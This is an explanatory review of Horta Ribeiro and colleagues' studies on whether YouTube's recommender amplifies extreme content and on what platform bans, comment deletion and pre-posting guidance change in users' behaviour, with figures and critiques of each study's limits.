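In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) used a simulation to show that two seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. By 2022, bots that clicked on one recommendation after another were getting increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos, while studies of real people had found that recommendations were not the main route to such videos.

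The simulated site has 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. The topics at either end appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The site uses collaborative filtering, recommending what people with similar histories have consumed. In one version, users click at random, as the bots did. Far-right items made up 12.5% of the catalogue, but for users who started with one, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. In the other, users choose according to their tastes. Those who started in the centre rarely saw or chose extreme items.

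Suppose, for example, that a site has 90 mainstream videos and 10 fringe ones, and a viewer likes each mainstream video ten times as much as each fringe one. If she chose from the catalogue in proportion to her liking, 1.1% of her choices would be fringe (10 points out of 910). Suppose the site then recommends 20 videos, four of them fringe. A bot that clicks at random would pick a fringe video 20% of the time, but the viewer, still choosing in proportion to her liking, would pick one only 2.4% of the time (4 points out of 164).

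Her mainstream choices make her look like other mainstream viewers, so suppose that only one of her next 20 recommendations is a fringe video. Her chance of picking it is 0.5%, which is lower than if she had no recommender. But the bot has been clicking on fringe videos and looks more like a fan of them, so the site recommends more.

The paper calls a topic amplified only when people consume more of it than they would by choosing freely from the whole catalogue. The site at first leads the viewer to watch more fringe videos than they would choose freely, and later fewer. This mechanism depends on how few people like a topic rather than on its politics, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that it could apply equally to Japanese carpentry.

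In the invented example, recommendations could amplify fringe viewing among devoted fans. A viewer with the opposite tastes would choose fringe videos 53% of the time from the whole catalogue, but 81% of the time if six of her 20 recommendations were fringe. In the paper's simulation, even users who started with far-right items did not consume more of them than their tastes implied, but the team tried only one set of parameters and describes the model as something like an existence proof. The model also holds tastes fixed, so the team could not use it to test whether recommendations gradually change what people want.

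### Counterfactual bots

Horta Ribeiro and West then joined Hosseinmardi's team to test the recommender on YouTube itself. The difficulty is that nobody can watch the same person both follow the recommendations and ignore them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approximated this with automated accounts:

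1. The team took a sequence of 120 videos that a real person had watched, from a panel of Americans who shared their desktop browsing in 2021 and 2022.
2. Four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same history for each of them.
3. One bot went on to watch the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.
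4. The team compared how partisan the bots' videos were, using a score for each channel.

It did this for 125 people, up to three times each. Heavy viewers of far-right videos are rare, so the team deliberately included many of them. The far-right group made up about 1% of all the histories but supplied 93 of the 125 people.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's viewing history. The baseline gap in the regression was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. Thirty such videos would add 0.06 to 0.09, which is about one standard deviation between videos on the team's scale (0.08).

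YouTube still recommended extremist videos to people who liked them. In Chen and colleagues' data, 41% of the recommendations beside an extremist channel's video were for another video from an extremist channel. But a heavy viewer who followed such recommendations blindly could end up with a less extreme mix of videos than the one they chose for themselves.

A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user starts watching different videos. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a centrist's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 centrist videos, regardless of the length of the far-right history. If that history was short, the homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 centrist videos, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared after 90. The homepage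 changed more slowly when the far-right history was longer.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the copying bot and the others the user's "preference", which is too strong because the real person had probably followed some recommendations too, both during those 120 videos and in the years before. The experiment compares people's actual viewing with viewing driven entirely by recommendations, not with viewing on a YouTube that has no recommender. It is therefore good evidence against the claim that the algorithm alone pushes people toward the far right, but weaker evidence that past recommendations had no part in forming their tastes. The team also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how YouTube responded.

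### Newer studies and today's YouTube

Since 2025, research has turned to whether recommendations change opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports experiments in which people chose up to five videos in one session. Some got recommendations that mostly matched the slant of the last video they watched, and others got an equal mix of both sides. The effects on political attitudes were limited, but experiments this short cannot rule out a slow effect over months.

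*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* extends the supply-and-demand argument by studying what creators produce as well as what viewers watch. It attributes extremism to both the algorithm and an uneven supply of information. The amplification paradox has a parallel outside YouTube in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025), where personalized recommenders suggested less content with warnings, such as gore, than users' own histories contained. Simpler methods that recommended popular or random items amplified such content most.

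Political slant is separate from extremism, and it differs between platforms. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) audited the platform with 360 bots and found the slant named in its title. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that bots on TikTok encountered a Republican skew. Findings about YouTube's recommender therefore don't necessarily apply to other platforms.

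The 2019 crawl no longer describes YouTube, because its main finding was that channel recommendations could lead to the Alt-right, and YouTube had disabled that feature by 2021. The case that viewers' own tastes matter most has held up better, since it rests on data from 2016–2019, 2020 and early 2023. But the most recent of these tests is more than three years old, and they all concern desktop computers. In the panels that Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared, the share of people who visited YouTube each month was 40% on phones and 20% on desktops.

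## What bans and moderation tools change

Besides changing what they recommend, platforms can remove a person, a community or a whole service, which is called deplatforming. Companies don't ban at random, so Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors treat bans as natural experiments. Milder tools, such as deleting single comments or guiding people as they write, are easier to test.

### Two communities that left Reddit

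In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities from Reddit to websites of their own. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017, and its members moved to incels.co. Members of r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum with links to the Alt-right, moved to thedonald.win in February 2020, when Reddit stopped most of them from posting. Reddit formally banned the forum that June.

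The team fitted one straight line to the daily figures for the 120 days before each move and another to the 120 days after, then measured the gap between the lines on the day of the move. r/The_Donald lost about 14,400 posts a day (55% of its earlier daily average), 65% of its active users and 30% of its newcomers. Among incels, posts fell by 73%, active users by 116% and newcomers by 150%. Falls can exceed 100% because r/Incels had been growing fast, so its fitted line was well above the earlier average by the day of the ban.

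Posting later recovered from this sudden drop. Over the full 120 days, thedonald.win had 2.7 million posts, compared with 3.0 million on the subreddit before the move. Incels.co had 411,000, compared with 358,000 on r/Incels, although the Reddit archive has gaps on a few days. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 and the protests that followed drove the rise on thedonald.win. The number of people posting fell more clearly, from 80,002 to 38,510 after the move to thedonald.win and from 18,088 to 2,270 after the move to Incels.co.

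The remaining users posted more per person, mainly because heavy posters were the most likely to move. The team found 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels with the same username on both sites. After moving, those from r/The_Donald typically posted 43% less and those from r/Incels 31% less. The most active quarter cut their posting by about three-quarters, which the team took to mean that the ban had not energised a dedicated core. Some of that fall is probably regression to the mean, since people selected for an unusually busy period tend to be less busy later.

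To look for radicalization, the team examined posts containing words for the communities' favourite targets, such as "leftist" or "feminism". In the Trump community, the share of these posts that Perspective rated as severely toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of the earlier average. It also rose by about a third among people with matching usernames, so the departure of milder members does not explain the whole increase. The incels' toxicity did not change significantly, although those with matching usernames used about 10% more hostile words. Toxicity scores are only a rough guide to radicalization, because people can express extreme views politely or swear without having extreme views.

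### Who moves, and what they bring back

*Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) studied two banned subreddits, r/The_Donald and r/fatpeoplehate. The second was a forum for abusing overweight people, and its members moved to a site called Voat. People whose Reddit posts had been more toxic and emotional were more likely to move, and people who had posted in a wide range of subreddits were less likely to. Those who did move were more likely to keep using Reddit too if they had posted in a wide range of subreddits or had been in contact with members who moved before the ban.

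Users active on both sites may bring habits from the new site back to Reddit. To test this, Russo, Verginer and colleagues (*Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, 2022) paired 1,478 of them with similar members of the same banned communities who posted only on Reddit. The communities were r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, a forum for feminists who reject trans women's identity as women. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change. For example, if toxicity rose by nine points among users of both sites and by five among Reddit-only users, the estimated effect would be four points.

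Both groups became more toxic on Reddit after the bans, but the increase was larger among people active on both sites, by 23% for r/The_Donald, 41% for r/GenderCritical and 20% for r/Incels. Former members of r/The_Donald and r/Incels who used both sites also posted more in subreddits similar to the banned one. The team found no such difference for r/GenderCritical, possibly because Reddit had banned many similar forums on the same day.

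The design accounts for stable differences between people, but not for changes in their mood or views. Anger at the ban, for example, might lead someone both to join the new site and to become more aggressive on Reddit. The gap widened fastest after about eight weeks, when most of these users first posted on the new site, which supports the spillover explanation. But the gap had begun to appear earlier, which fits the anger explanation better.

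Fringe communities also recruit on Reddit before any ban. *Stranger Danger!* (2023), by Russo, Horta Ribeiro and West, estimates that exchanging comments with a member of a fringe community raised an outsider's chance of posting in that community by up to 4.2 percentage points. The team found no such effect for ordinary communities.

Some people may leave a movement after a ban. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, studied r/exredpill, a support forum for people leaving the manosphere. Participation rose after Reddit banned related communities, but not after it quarantined them by hiding them from search and warning visitors. Russo and colleagues conclude that moderation acts as a "deradicalization catalyst". Forum activity is limited evidence for that claim, because someone can post in a recovery forum without leaving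 the movement.

### The Parler shutdown

Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with far-right users and conspiracy theorists, on January 11, 2021, five days after the riot at the US Capitol. Parler was offline until February 25. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, used panels of 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 phone users who let the Nielsen Company track their browsing. The panels recorded reading as well as posting and covered ten other fringe platforms, including Gab, Rumble and Telegram.

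The team compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 who had spent that long on other fringe platforms but not on Parler. Relative to the comparison group, Parler users' chance of visiting Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on desktops and 17.6 on phones. Their chance of visiting another fringe platform rose by 10.9 and 15.9 points. The net effect on their use of fringe platforms was small and not statistically significant.

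The comparison group was already using the platforms that Parler users moved to. If the newcomers made Gab livelier and its existing users visited more often, the estimated increase is too low. The study measured whether someone visited on a given day, not how long they stayed or what they read. The shutdown lasted six weeks during political turmoil, so a permanent one in a quieter period might have a different effect.

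### Attention to banned influencers

In *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues measured the general public's interest in banned influencers. They collected 165 bans of 101 influencers between 2016 and 2021, including the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, and tracked Google searches for each person and views of their Wikipedia page. They compared banned influencers with those whom platforms had not yet banned but later would.

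After 12 months, bans had reduced Google searches by an estimated 63% (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and Wikipedia views by 43% (24% to 57%). A scandal often comes just before a ban. The team argues that the scandal could only increase later attention, and that the true effect is therefore at least this large. This is not certain, because a scandal can also cost someone a job or allies, and they might have faded from view without a ban.

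Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that platforms consider temporary bans, because their effects did not differ significantly from those of permanent ones. But on Google, the interval for the difference ran from 46% less attention to 135% more, so the data are compatible with temporary bans being much less or much more effective than permanent ones.

### How the results fit together

The studies seem to disagree about whether bans work because they measured different things. Suppose 1,000 people see an influencer's posts each day on a large platform, and 100 of them are devoted fans. After a ban, the fans follow him to a fringe site, and the other 900 forget about him. His audience has shrunk by 90%, and he will find it harder to recruit new followers. Yet his fans spend as much time on fringe content as before, and their conversation may become more toxic on a site with few rules.

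Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar explanation in the influencer paper. They conjecture that bans mostly reduce attention from people who come across an influencer by chance, while dedicated followers seek the person out. No study has tested this directly.

Other researchers report broadly similar results. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* reports that members of two banned subreddits were generally less active after they moved to Voat. According to *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023), people banned from Twitter differed from similar users who were not banned only in how active they were on Gettr, a fringe platform, and how long they stayed there. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) reports that toxicity fell on Parler, another fringe platform, after it tightened its rules, although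 users shared more links to questionable sources.

The evidence on Twitter's mass bans after the Capitol riot is mixed. McCabe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that removing about 70,000 accounts reduced the misinformation shared by those users and by people who had followed them. They could not say by how much, because the riot itself also changed what people posted. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that vaccine content fell from the community Twitter had targeted but rose from other right-wing influencers and commentators. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* reports that posting frequency changed differently after the bans among users with more extreme views than among moderate users.

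### Deleting comments on Facebook

Most moderation applies to single posts and comments. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments from summer 2022 in a joint project with Meta. Facebook's software scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment if its score passed one threshold, unless a reader chose to see all comments. It deleted the comment and warned the author if the score passed a higher threshold.

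The team used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and below a cut-off. Suppose Facebook deletes comments that score 0.90 or more. Comments with scores of 0.899 and 0.901 are practically alike, so if the people who wrote them behave differently afterwards, deletion is the likely reason.

In practice, some comments below the threshold are deleted because users report them, and some above it stay up because other systems protect them. Suppose Facebook deletes 70% of the comments just above the threshold and 20% of those just below, and that in the following week authors just above it break the rules 0.17 times on average and authors just below it 0.23 times. Crossing the threshold then raises the deletion rate by 50 percentage points and lowers the average number of violations by 0.06. The effect of a deletion is therefore 0.06 divided by 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

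The actual estimate for first-time offenders was very close to this, at 0.117 fewer violations in a week, compared with an average of 0.23 just below the threshold. They also posted 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13, so some of the improvement came from commenting less. After four weeks, the reduction in violations was 0.19, while the reduction in comments was no longer significant. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, had 0.28 fewer violations over four weeks.

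Deleting a comment also affected the rest of the thread. In threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, deletion prevented 0.95 later violations, compared with an average of 1.5 just below the threshold. The reduction was almost as large (0.88) when the team excluded the person whose comment was deleted. These threads also received 13 fewer later comments, compared with an average of 28. In longer threads the effect on violations was not significant, but the interval ran from 3.0 fewer violations to 7.6 more, which is too wide to show that deletion makes no difference there.

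Hiding comments had no significant effect on later behaviour. Comments just below the deletion threshold were generally hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing. It also provides little evidence about comments far from the thresholds, such as explicit threats.

### Guidance before posting

Moderators can also review posts before they appear. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Post Approvals in Online Communities*, analysed 233,402 Facebook groups, some of which began to require approval for every post. The groups that did so then had fewer but higher-quality posts. Their leaders did not spend significantly more time there on average, though the groups tended to appoint more leaders. Groups usually adopted approvals after a surge in activity, which makes it harder to separate the effect of approvals from the effect of the surge ending.

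Post Guidance, a Reddit feature, checks a draft against a community's rules while the user is writing. If a subreddit requires questions, for example, the feature can block a title that doesn't end in a question mark and explain why. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested it with two co-authors from Reddit in a randomized trial on 33 subreddits. Each person who began a post was assigned at random to have the feature or not, and the team followed them for 28 days:

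| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts not removed | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts but had more posts that stayed up. The paper reports a 5.8% increase (p = 0.03), although its counts imply 5.3% per person. Removals by AutoModerator, Reddit's automatic filter, fell by 34.9%, and reports from other users fell by 9.4%. Moderators often review these removals and reports, so they probably had less work, but the team did not measure their time. Removals by the moderators themselves did not change significantly.

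Users with the feature received 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes on their posts, much more than the small rise in surviving posts would explain. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that the gain may shrink if everyone has the feature, because posts compete for attention. The users themselves did not become more active in the community.

Among people who submitted at least one post, those with the feature were active on 14% more days, but moderators also removed 17.7% more of their contributions. These comparisons are no longer fully randomized, because the feature discouraged some people from posting and those who still posted may have been keener to begin with. The trial also covered only desktop users, in communities that had chosen to take part, and Reddit employees helped some of the moderators refine the rules.

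Bonsai, a system built by Omar El Malki, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, instead gives readers control over their social media feeds. Readers describe the feed they want in plain language, and the system uses a language model to create it. *Bonsai* (2025) reports a trial of several weeks with 15 users of the social network Bluesky. Participants felt more in control of what they saw, but some found designing a feed tiring. The trial was too small to show whether many people would make the effort.

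### Horta Ribeiro's position on deplatforming

In his papers, Horta Ribeiro neither opposes bans nor treats them as a complete solution. In 2020, he and his colleagues advised that if platforms ban a community, they should do so early, before it has enough members to thrive elsewhere. This is a reasonable inference from the fall in newcomers, but the team did not compare early bans with late ones.

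The papers from 2022 and 2023 focus more on side effects. Russo and colleagues, including Horta Ribeiro, wrote in the spillover paper that community bans "are no silver bullets" and urged platforms to use them judiciously. They suggested that Reddit could also make posts by former members of a banned community less visible. After the Parler study, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues proposed acting against several fringe platforms at once, or acting before a period of unrest rather than after it.

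In the influencer paper, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues noted that companies often explain permanent bans poorly and offer no clear way back. They linked temporary bans to calls for more transparent, consistent and accountable moderation. Over the same years, Horta Ribeiro's research expanded from how platforms punish violations to how they can prevent them. The Post Guidance paper calls prevention "transformative", which overstates a 5 or 6% rise in surviving posts, though automatic removals fell substantially.
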